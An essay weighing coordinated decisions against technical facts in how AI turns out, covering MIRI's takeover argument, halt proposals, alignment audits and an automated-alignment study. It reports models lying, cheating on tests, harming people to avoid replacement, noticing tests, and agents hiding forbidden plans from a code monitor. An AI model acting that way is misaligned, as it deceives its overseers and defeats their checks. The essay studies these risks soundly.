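# Coordinated decisions and technical facts: which matters more for how AI turns out

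## What is being compared, and what it means for one cause to matter more

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. People who think they may succeed disagree about what will decide whether the result is good or catastrophic. Some give most weight to technical facts, especially how hard it is to make a very capable system safe. Others give most weight to whether companies and governments make the right decisions together and in time. The answer affects where money, careers and political effort should go. It also depends a good deal on what "matters more" means, and people do not always use the phrase in the same way.

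### One company, one rival and a doubtful model

Suppose a company has finished training a model more capable than any before it. In tests, the model sometimes gets around the restrictions its engineers set and leaves misleading records of what it did. The engineers can't tell whether this is a superficial fault or the beginning of a more serious problem. They want four months to find out, but the company's nearest rival will have a comparable model in three.

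If the model is safe, the company can release it tomorrow without terrible consequences. If it is unsafe, much depends on whether the company and its rival both wait. Good will between the two firms cannot make the model safe, but it can give someone time to try. A fix also does no good if the firm that has it releases the model before applying it.

The engineers' doubt is about *alignment*, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The four months are a *safety cost*, the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe (many writers call it the alignment tax). The three months are the company's *lead*, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. Here the safety cost is larger than the lead, so the company would fall behind if it alone took the four months. This makes the situation a *race*, a competition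 in which each developer gains by being first and can get there sooner by spending less on safety. If the engineers had needed only two weeks, the tests would have gone ahead however fiercely the firms competed.

The case is invented but plausible. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the people building AI in the United States are coming to agree that progress may soon need to slow, and that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both held back. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement about this problem, "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing* is deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can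 keep up. The signatories call for neither a stop nor a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing because, in the words of the letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do it now.

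Whether two firms face a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on technical facts and on what the firms believe about them. If both were certain that the new model would escape everyone's control, including its maker's, neither would gain by building it first, and neither would need a treaty to hold back. If both were certain that it was safe, neither would have reason to hold back. The dilemma is strongest when the danger is real but uncertain and each firm can persuade itself that its own model is the safer one.

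### Facts, decisions and what lies between them

*Technical fundamentals* are facts about AI that no decision changes quickly. Four come up repeatedly. The first is how difficult alignment is. The second is how fast capabilities grow. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and he describes political institutions as very slow by comparison. Growth could speed up further through *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The third is how much computing power the strongest systems require, which limits how many parties can build them. The fourth is the balance of attack and defence, meaning whether a given level of AI helps people who break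 into computer networks or design pathogens more than it helps people who guard against them.

The other side of the comparison is decisions. Developers choose when to release a model and how much to spend on testing it. Governments choose whether to regulate, subsidise, restrict exports or negotiate. Courts, insurers, standards bodies and research funders choose what evidence of safety they will accept and what work they will pay for. A *coordinated decision* is a choice that two or more of these parties make together, or make on condition that the others do the same. The company that waits four months is coordinating if it promised to wait provided that its rival did too, but not if it decided to wait on its own.

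A *timely decision* is one that somebody makes while its options are still open and enough is known to choose well. A decision can come too late or too early. Once the rival has released its model, the two firms can no longer agree to wait, and two years earlier neither would have known which fault to test for.

A fair number of items belong partly to both lists. The safety cost is a fact on any given day, but next year's figure depends on how much research people fund this year. A lead results from past investment, export controls and sometimes theft, though it looks like a technical matter. How fast capabilities grow depends on what engineers find is possible and on how much computing power investors decide to buy. *Verification*, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, needs instruments that work and governments willing to let inspectors use them. Even "the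 difficulty of alignment" can mean either how hard the problem is in principle or how hard it is for the people now working on it to solve before someone builds a dangerous system. The second depends partly on staffing and deadlines.

Two writers who agree on what is true will still reach opposite conclusions about which kind of cause matters more if one counts the lead and the state of alignment research as technical facts and the other counts them as products of past choices. The extreme position is *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops along a path that individual choices hardly alter. A determinist would count most of the decisions as technical facts too.

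### Three meanings of "matters more"

Someone who says that alignment matters more than coordination may mean that it explains more of the difference between possible futures. On this view, good futures differ from bad ones mostly in how hard alignment turned out to be.

The claim may instead be about what people can change. There is little point working on a cause that nobody can change, even if it explains most of the difference between futures. A smaller cause that people can change with modest effort may deserve all the attention.

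Saying that a cause matters more may also mean that a good result is impossible without it. A necessary cause may still explain little about why results differ, and it may not be a useful thing to change. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire, but it explains almost none of the difference between houses that burn and houses that do not, and fire inspectors don't try to change it.

Confusion between the first two of these has a long history in genetics, where people argued for decades about whether genes or environment matter more. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin held that the question has no answer in the form people want, because causes that interact have no fixed shares in the result. If two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution to the wall by counting the bricks he laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and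 the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volume of mortar and the volume of brick.

Scientists usually get round this problem by asking how much of the *variation* in height across a population goes with genetic differences, rather than how much of one person's height comes from genes. Their method, the analysis of variance, does produce percentages. Lewontin objected that these percentages describe one population at one time. They depend on which genes and environments are common in it, and they reveal little about how the causes work. He was writing against people who took heritability, the share of variation that goes with genetic differences, as a measure of how little medicine or schooling could do. He pointed out that a simple change in the environment could completely alter even a trait with a heritability of 100%, which is why inborn disorders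 of metabolism can be treated.

### The ranking can flip while every causal fact stays the same

The same trouble arises with AI, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Let "catastrophe" mean that misaligned AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. Writers call the probability of this *takeover risk*, and published estimates of it differ widely. Suppose this probability depends only on whether alignment is easy or hard, and on whether the main developers and governments coordinate.

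| Chance of catastrophe | With coordination | Without coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment easy | 2% | 10% |
| Alignment hard | 30% | 90% |

Suppose also that each factor is an even chance, independent of the other. The analysis of variance splits each cell's distance from the overall average into parts:

Y − m = (D − m) + (C − m) + I

Here Y is the chance of catastrophe in a given cell, and m is the average over all four cells, which is 33%. D is the average over cells with the same difficulty (6% if alignment is easy, 60% if it is hard), and C is the average over cells with the same state of coordination (16% with it, 50% without). The interaction, I, is what remains of Y − m after subtracting D − m and C − m. D differs from m by 27 points and C by 17, and I is either 13 or −13 points in every cell. Squaring these gives 729, 289 and 169, which add up to a total variance of 1,187. Difficulty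 therefore explains about 61% of the variance, coordination 24% and their interaction 14%.

Now keep the table exactly as it is, and suppose only that alignment is 90% likely to be hard.

| Share of the variance (rounded) | Hard alignment 50% likely | Hard alignment 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of alignment | 61% | 24% |
| Coordination | 24% | 70% |
| Interaction | 14% | 6% |

The ranking has flipped because hard worlds are now common, even though no causal fact has changed. Coordination still removes 60 points of risk in worlds where alignment is hard and only 8 where it is easy.

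A person who is certain that alignment is hard must say that its difficulty explains none of the variance, because it no longer varies, even if that difficulty is the whole reason for the person's alarm. Lewontin describes the counterpart in genetics, where a gene with a powerful effect contributes nothing to the variance in a population if everybody carries the same version. Geneticists can at least measure a population, but there will be only one transition to advanced AI, so the "population" of futures is just somebody's probabilities. Two people can therefore agree on every cell of the table and still disagree about which cause matters more, because one of them thinks alignment is more likely to be hard.

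Settling the question of coordination can increase uncertainty, so coordination's share of the variance doesn't measure how much uncertainty would vanish if the question were settled. In the example with even chances, if everyone learns that coordination will fail, the risk is either 10% or 90%, and the variance rises from 1,187 to 1,600. Lewontin shows the same effect with genes and temperature, where holding one factor constant can leave more variation than before. He allows one exception to his general complaint. The analysis of variance can recover the real causal relations when the effects of two causes simply add, so that each makes the same difference whatever the state of the other. The effects here are far from additive, since coordination changes the risk by 60 points in one case and 8 in the other.

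### What a change is worth depends on the alternative

In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008), a paper on analysis of variance (ANOVA), the philosopher Robert Northcott defines the strength of a cause as the level of the effect with the cause present, minus its level under some stated alternative, with the background conditions held the same. In symbols this is E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W), where E is the level of the effect, C₁ the actual state of the cause, C₀ the alternative and W the background. A cause's strength therefore depends on which alternative is chosen.

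His illustration is a field of plants whose height depends on fertiliser and breed. In his made-up figures, the analysis of variance gives fertiliser a score of 5,400 and breed a score of 150. But a farmer needs to know how much height a budget will add, and that depends on which changes it will pay for. If it will pay for either a large improvement in fertiliser or a modest improvement in breed, fertiliser adds 7.5 units of height and breed 2.5. If it will pay for either a small improvement in fertiliser or a complete change of breed, fertiliser adds 3 units and breed 5. The two effects simply add in this field, so even in Lewontin's favourable case the farmer cannot use the shares of variance to decide what to buy.

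The same is true of the invented AI table. In the version where alignment is 90% likely to be hard, coordination explains 70% of the variance and the difficulty of alignment explains 24%. Diplomacy that raises the chance of coordination from 50% to 60% lowers the average risk by about 5.5 percentage points. Research that lowers the chance that alignment is hard from 90% to 80%, by making it easy in one out of nine of the worlds where it would have been hard, lowers the average risk by 5.4 points. The two benefits are nearly equal despite the difference in shares, so which to prefer depends on which ten-point change costs less, and the analysis of variance doesn't measure cost.

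Lewontin thought it meaningless to divide responsibility for a single outcome between interacting causes. Northcott thinks it can be done, even for a single plant, as long as one says what each cause is being compared with. This disagreement matters for AI because the AI transition happens only once. On Northcott's view, it is fair to ask how much coordination contributed to the outcome, provided one specifies what coordination is being compared with.

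### Must everything succeed, or is one success enough?

The third meaning is necessity, and people who worry about AI disagree sharply about it. On one model, technical work, careful deployment and coordination must all succeed. Somebody has to find a way to align the system. The organisation that holds the system has to tell a real solution from a false one, and wait to deploy until it has a real one. Its rivals must not pressure it into deploying early. Any single failure can be fatal. A careful firm that is weeks from a working method may hear a false report that a competitor is about to launch, and launch first. A government with no rivals may come under a leader who sees no danger. Careful and well-coordinated governments may wait ten years for a method that never arrives, until someone in charge tires of waiting and decides the system is probably fine.

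The reply is that either a technical solution or competent governance would mostly suffice. Governments that could keep everyone from building dangerous systems for as long as necessary would not have to solve alignment. And if alignment had a complete and cheap solution, every developer would have its own reasons to use it, and governments would have little left to enforce. Even a very pessimistic argument can allow for either route. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do science and engineering at a human level. Its premise that developers will scale such systems to lethal capability holds only "absent alignment breakthroughs or global coordination breakthroughs", so its argument for ruin depends on neither kind of breakthrough happening.

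The reply is stronger against AI takeover than against other dangers. Even if an AI system does exactly what its owner wants, a small group that owns it might use it to rule everyone else. For governance to be enough on its own, it has to last indefinitely, through changes of government and as computing gets cheaper. Most people who say that one success would be enough also concede that neither is likely to be complete.

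We cannot distinguish these models by their variance shares. Suppose everything must succeed, so that the risk is 2% when alignment is easy and people coordinate, and 90% in the other three cases. If all four cases are equally likely, then difficulty, coordination and their interaction each explain a third of the variance. Now suppose either one is enough, so that the risk is 90% when both are missing and 2% otherwise. The shares are again a third each. But the practical advice is opposite, because in the first model success in one area reduces the risk only if the other also succeeds, while in the second model a second success doesn't reduce it any further.

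Part of the disagreement may be about how much risk is tolerable, since people can believe the same table and still accept different levels of risk. In the original table, someone who will accept at most 5% needs both easy alignment and coordination, because only the 2% cell is within that limit. Someone who will accept 10% needs easy alignment but not coordination. For someone who will accept 30%, either one is enough.

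The models also give closer results if successes are correlated, which seems likely. Governments competent enough to fund alignment research well are probably better at negotiating too, and a reliable way to tell whether an AI is aligned would help engineers, executives and treaty inspectors. If each requirement has a 50% chance of success and they are independent, three that must all succeed do so 12.5% of the time, while at least one of two succeeds 75% of the time. If they all succeed or fail together because they depend on the same underlying competence, both figures become 50%.

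## The view that the difficulty of alignment decides the outcome

Many people who worry about AI takeover think the result depends mostly on how hard it is to align a system far more capable than its makers. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph of the possibilities that people in the field still use to explain their views. Its horizontal axis marks five levels of difficulty: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P vs. NP, and impossible. P vs. NP is the open mathematical question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check. Mathematicians have worked on it since 1971 and can't tell how close they are.

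The scale in Olah's graph runs from problems that need more work to problems that need an idea nobody has had. The United States could reach the Moon by hiring enough engineers, but no government could be sure of getting a proof about P and NP that way. Where alignment falls on this scale therefore makes a large difference to how much coordination is worth. The graph does not show what that difference is, but it is fairly easy to work out.

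| If alignment is as hard as | It would take | Coordination would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Something trivial | What developers already do | Almost nothing against takeover |
| The steam engine | Ordinary engineering, testing and repair | A check on developers who skip the work |
| Apollo | A very large effort over many years | Money, and time to finish |
| P vs. NP | An idea nobody has yet | A halt of unknown length |
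| Something impossible | Nothing would work | A permanent agreement not to build |

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) drew similar conclusions from three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely enough, and the main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in power between countries. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence of this so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building one. If the problem is only nearly unsolvable, Anthropic suggested halting AI progress while safety research continues.

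### The case that the first failure is the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that alignment is very difficult. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay from the same year, makes much the same argument step by step.

This view begins with the claim that AI will not stop at human level. Computers have usually far surpassed people soon after matching them at a task. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and outclassed every human player in three days. MIRI expects something similar for intellectual work in general, because computer hardware is fast and AI can help improve AI. The result would be *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including science and war.

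Such a system would pursue goals, in the sense that it would keep steering towards a result despite obstacles, much as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing for a win. MIRI doesn't mean that it would have desires or feelings. A system needs this persistence to carry a long project through, but if its goal is wrong, the persistence becomes dangerous, because people who try to correct the system or switch it off are also obstacles.

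MIRI then argues that the goal would probably be wrong. Engineers don't write a modern AI system's goals. They adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. MIRI's example of how this goes wrong is evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who like sweet and fatty food. That taste served them well until junk food became available.

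On this view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal even without malice, because it would take the resources people need to live and would have reason to remove anyone who might build a rival. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

These problems would be less alarming if engineers could solve them by trial and error, as they do with today's models. MIRI thinks they can't, because the most important tests are impossible to run safely. A weak system has no real chance of taking over, so its good behavior is little evidence of what a stronger one would do with that chance. It is like testing whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods developed before AI is able to defeat humanity will have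 to work on the first try once it is.

Many alignment researchers reject this sharp division. Companies release a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and give them more to do as they improve. These researchers argue that if alignment methods were failing, the harm would grow from leaked data to serious damage well before any system could kill everyone, and people would notice.

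If misaligned systems can reliably hide their aims above some level of ability, and takeover requires a much higher level, researchers could study misalignment only in systems that can't yet hide it reliably. They would have to hope that their remedies also worked on more capable systems, and they might have very little time if AI was speeding up its own development. Careful sceptics and believers both seem to think that experiments on current models can show only indirectly whether there is a gap between the two levels and how wide it is.

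### If nobody can build it safely, only an agreement helps

MIRI began with alignment research, but since 2023 it has shifted its focus towards policy and public communication, even though one might expect people who accept its argument to put everything into alignment research.

On this view, if no available method works, a careful developer gets the same result as a careless one. Longer testing, a larger safety team or a more responsible country in the lead can change only when the fatal system is built or who builds it. MIRI also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would help, because too few experts could tell a real solution from a lethal one and many people would have incentives to oversell their own. The only remaining option is not to build the system, and every developer has to refuse, because one company's refusal wouldn't stop the others.

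The people who think alignment is hardest therefore also put the most weight on coordination. They think its difficulty explains the danger, but that only an agreement could change the outcome.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, compare such an agreement with three alternatives. Their preferred course begins with an *off switch*, the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide, largely by tracking specialised chips. Governments would later use it for a *halt*, a moratorium on frontier AI that might last decades.

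One alternative is a US national project, in which the American government races to build superintelligence and use it to control AI development everywhere. Another is a light-touch world much like the present one, with companies in charge. The third is a threat of sabotage, in which great powers hold each other back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher rate each course on four dangers.

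| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The national project does well on misuse because a government can guard its models better than companies can. It does badly on other risks because it has to win an arms race, align the system it builds, and then avoid becoming a tyranny. Mutual sabotage works only while each country can see what its rivals are doing and can wreck their projects before they produce a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher think this holds today, when training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but it may not last.

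The halt gets the best ratings, but the comparison favours it somewhat. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they seem to describe a halt that governments have already achieved. The difficulty of achieving one appears in a separate list of drawbacks, along with slower benefits from AI and the lack of a plan for what comes afterwards. An attempt that failed, or held in only some countries, could leave the world in one of the other three situations. Barnett and Scher concede that there is too little political will for a halt now, so they ask first for the means to carry one out.

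The ratings for loss of control also depend on how hard alignment is. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks alignment is as easy as developing the steam engine would lower that rating for the national project and the light-touch world. They would also give much more weight to the benefits lost in a halt, but the argument about war would still apply.

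### Two researchers at one company read the same evidence differently

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence until 2024 and now works on alignment at Anthropic. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) explains why he has become more optimistic. Early in 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo. Developers were increasingly relying on *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and several of the resulting models lied or cheated on programming tests. He now thinks the memo was too pessimistic.

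His main evidence comes from automated audits. One AI system puts a model into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that the model could prevent by harming someone, and another judges what the model does. On this measure, Anthropic's Claude models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Simple remedies were enough for one worrying class of behaviour, in which models acting on their own harmed people to avoid replacement. It fell to essentially zero and stayed there after Anthropic added some training examples and adjusted the rewards.

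A model might behave well in an audit because it recognises that it is being audited. Leike thinks this explains only a small part of the improvement. Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made one model, Claude Opus 4.5, more likely to notice tests, and the finished model noticed tests less often and behaved better. He does not claim the same for other companies' models.

Leike accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but he argues that people may not have to work it out themselves. They need an AI system that is about as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. Human experts could still understand that system's work, and the system could eventually learn to align a superintelligence if people could have done so.

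Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agrees with much of this. He leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks current models are mostly well aligned, and calls automating alignment research a very good plan. If the only remaining task were to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, he would place the problem at the trivial or steam-engine end of Olah's scale and would not expect developers to fail. But he thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still quite possible, because the reasons to expect alignment to be hard have mostly not come up yet.

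People can still read what a model did and tell whether it was wrong. Once a model's work is too complicated for that, people can no longer correct it. The misaligned models that researchers have found so far were also easy to catch, since they often stated their bad intentions in their visible reasoning.

Early in 2024, Hubinger had estimated the probabilities of three routes to misalignment. He gave a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and has since lowered it to 1–5%. He gave a 10–15% chance that later training would bring out a malign character the model had learned to imitate. He gave his highest figure, 20–25%, to training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, where gaining resources and influence helps a system succeed. This route still worries him most, and developers have done too little such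 training to provide much evidence either way.

Leike and Hubinger mostly agree about what has happened. Leike takes success with today's models as a sign that developers can probably keep up, while Hubinger thinks it is little evidence about problems that have yet to appear. Hubinger's caution seems better founded on this point, since the audits measure behaviour that people can still judge. But Leike's optimism has a different basis, and a large study has since tested part of it.

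### What automated researchers have managed so far

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults to correct, including deception, flattery, power seeking and inventing facts. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. The agents then shared their results and tried again. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

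Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not win by improving only some benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged general ability.

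The best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison was uneven because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either.

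A smaller experiment comes closer to what Leike has in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. This early version had received only a little alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found some 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

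The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed its code. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

These results strengthen the case that known, measurable faults can be fixed with few resources, but Hubinger already found that part of the problem the least worrying. Without a benchmark, an agent has no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines this situation and argues that automated research could persuade developers that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work.

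Somebody eventually has to combine all the evidence into one estimate of whether the next model is safe. No benchmark exists for that judgement, and people make it badly. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous model one time in five. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if they fail independently, but one time in five if they share a mistaken assumption and always fail together. Research by many copies of one AI model is especially likely to share mistakes, according to Bowkis and colleagues, and training on human approval leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

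They also point out that capabilities work suffers less from this problem, because a developer can usually measure whether a model has become more capable. Automation might therefore speed up the dangerous part of AI research more than the protective part. If so, better automated researchers would make the timing of development matter more.

### Developers can fail at an easy problem

One objection to Hubinger's confidence about the steam-engine end of the scale is that engineers took some two centuries to make steam engines safe, and learned a good deal from boilers that burst. When Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle around 1769, he faced problems of steering and braking that didn't arise with steam pumps. By one account he drove it into a wall, but other people could still go on to build better vehicles.

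Developers might not get a second attempt at aligning a superintelligence. A developer could align one model properly, then use the same methods on a much stronger successor, where they fail because of a flaw that a few weeks of work would have fixed. If the successor passes the old tests and escapes, it is too late to fix the flaw. A developer might also know exactly what to do but skip it because a rival is close behind. In both cases the problem is easy, in the sense that a patient developer would solve it.

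This objection shows that the amount of work a problem needs is separate from the number of failures it permits, and Olah's scale mainly describes the work, though the objection doesn't show that developers would be careless. If alignment were trivial, so that the ordinary way of building a system also made it safe, even a reckless company would succeed. If alignment is harder than that but still possible, the conduct of developers affects the result.

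Difficulty also depends on how much time and effort people allow. Suppose alignment takes D researcher-years of work, R researchers are working on it, and somebody will build a dangerous system in T years. The researchers finish in time if

R × T ≥ D

In a hypothetical case, 5,000 researchers have four years to solve alignment, so they can do 20,000 researcher-years of work. If the problem needs 10,000, they finish without any agreement between developers to slow down. If it needs 30,000, they fail unless an agreement doubles their time to eight years. If it needs a million, they fail even with eight years, and only a very long halt or a far larger workforce would be enough. A modest slowdown therefore matters most for problems of middling difficulty.

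Automation can increase each researcher's output but also shorten the time available. If AI tools triple that output but bring the dangerous system forward from four years away to one, the total falls from 20,000 researcher-years to the equivalent of 15,000. Leike himself warns that faster AI progress may leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence, and Hubinger fears that developers "locked in a race" may not have time to let automated researchers finish.

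Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". MIRI would answer that extra effort helps little if nobody can recognise a correct solution, and the formula does assume that every year of work brings the work closer to completion.

Nobody knows how difficult alignment is, and developers may not find out in time to act on it. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. People would expect to see a run of well-behaved models if alignment were easy, but they might also see one if it were hard and the hard part had not begun.

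## The view that technology takes its course whatever anyone decides

More time for alignment research would help only if somebody could provide it, and technological determinists doubt that anybody can. They argue that companies and governments have much less choice about what they build than they think, because anyone who turns down a useful technology falls behind competitors who adopt it.

People often confuse a strong and a weak form of this view. In the strong form, no choice alters the path. If a machine is possible and useful, somebody will build it, whatever a company or a parliament decides. In the weak form, choices alter only details and dates, such as which firm builds the machine first or whether it arrives in one decade or the next. Negotiations about AI would be pointless if the strong form were true, but not if only the weak form were, since a ten-year delay might be what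 the negotiators wanted.

### How competition could take the choice away

Critics use the word "determinism" more than believers do, mostly to dismiss other people's claims. The political scientist Allan Dafoe complained of this in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) and tried to rescue the useful part of the idea. He treats determinism as a family of claims with two themes. One is that technology is autonomous, meaning it develops largely outside anyone's control. The other is that technology shapes society. A person can believe either without the other. For example, someone might think that the printing press transformed Europe and that a few people's decisions explain when and where it appeared. Only the claim about autonomy would make coordinated decisions about AI futile.

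Constructivists, who oppose determinism, hold that social groups shape technology to suit their own interests and ideas. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right under different conditions, most prominently at different scales. A researcher who follows one laboratory for a year sees arguments, accidents and personal ambition, while one who compares civilisations over thousands of years sees farming, metalworking and writing appear repeatedly.

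Dafoe's explanation for the large-scale pattern is *military-economic adaptationism*, which works roughly like natural selection:

1. Societies and firms try different technologies, and different ways of organising themselves around them.
2. Some of these bring more wealth or military power.
3. The groups that adopt them grow, win wars or take customers, and rivals start copying them.
4. The groups that refuse lose ground until they give in, or until somebody conquers them or drives them out of business.
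5. Eventually nearly everyone left uses the technology, including people who would have preferred a world without it.

Japan's history fits this view fairly well. Its rulers shut out most foreign contact from the 1630s, and for two centuries the country fell behind in industry and weapons without suffering much for it. In 1853 American steam warships arrived to demand trade, and Japan was too weak to refuse for long. A new government took power in 1868, imported railways, factories and modern weapons as fast as it could, and by 1905 had defeated Russia in a war. Japan could do without these technologies only while it was isolated from the countries that had them.

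How quickly competition punishes a refusal depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and only one adopts a new technology. If the adopter grows at a rate *a* and the other at a rate *r*, then after *t* years the ratio of their economies is

((1 + a) / (1 + r))ᵗ

If the adopter grows 3% a year and the country that refused grows 2%, the adopter's economy takes about 71 years to become twice as large as the other's. If the adopter grows 30% a year instead, this takes less than three years, so the country that refused would have to reconsider within a single presidential term.

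The mechanism can also fail. A group that refuses a technology can survive if the advantage is small or slow to arrive, if a substitute works nearly as well, or if an agreement protects the group from its rivals. Adopters also gain no advantage if the technology ruins them. Dafoe presents his mechanism as a special case of a broader theory of selection, which also covers mild forms of constructivism. Besides war and trade, laws and customs can presumably also affect which technologies survive.

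### Inventions rarely depend on one inventor

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is perhaps the strongest recent statement of determinism about AI. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who works at MIRI) and his coauthors founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but can't keep it from reaching the valley floor.

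They start from the fact that inventions build on one another. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Once the earlier steps have been taken, the next one often follows quickly and in several places. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and neither knew of the other's work. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain built jet engines independently in the 1930s.

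How inevitable a technology looks depends on the level of detail at which its history is examined, as the telephone shows. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application on 14 February 1876, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. The order affected which of them became famous, but the world would have had a telephone either way.

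This argument is at least a century old. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, based it largely on a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, though nobody can know them in advance. Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which looks inevitable once there are railways and electric motors.

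A list of examples can't tell us how common independent discovery is, a question Clancy takes up in *How common is independent discovery?* Such a list also leaves out useful things that nobody invented. *Are technologies inevitable* outlines the argument that the range of possible technologies is enormous and that people have explored it haphazardly. It also outlines the reply that the useful part of that range may be small and that inventors may be able to reach it by many routes.

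I think the larger problem is different.

The people in these cases were all trying to succeed, and usually nobody was trying to stop them. Hall and Héroult both wanted cheap aluminium. Their story is good evidence that one researcher's resignation wouldn't prevent an invention, but weak evidence about what a law or a treaty could do.

The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote in support, thought independent discovery was the normal pattern in science. But his paper *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* describes discoveries as "virtually inevitable" only once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Funding and law can affect how many investigators do so.

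Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the ancestors of the Aztecs and the Europeans had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Both societies still had irrigated farming, street grids, currency, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes. This is better evidence than the patents, because neither society could have copied the other. But it concerns what happens over thousands of years, and a decision about AI may need to hold for only ten years.

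For AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That gap is short, but the comparison doesn't explain how the chips came to exist. *Progression of the Inevitable* treats the steady improvement of chips as evidence of inevitability too, because the trend has held despite attempts to shift it. Yet from the 1990s chipmakers drew up joint roadmaps that used this trend as a target, so coordination helped keep it steady.

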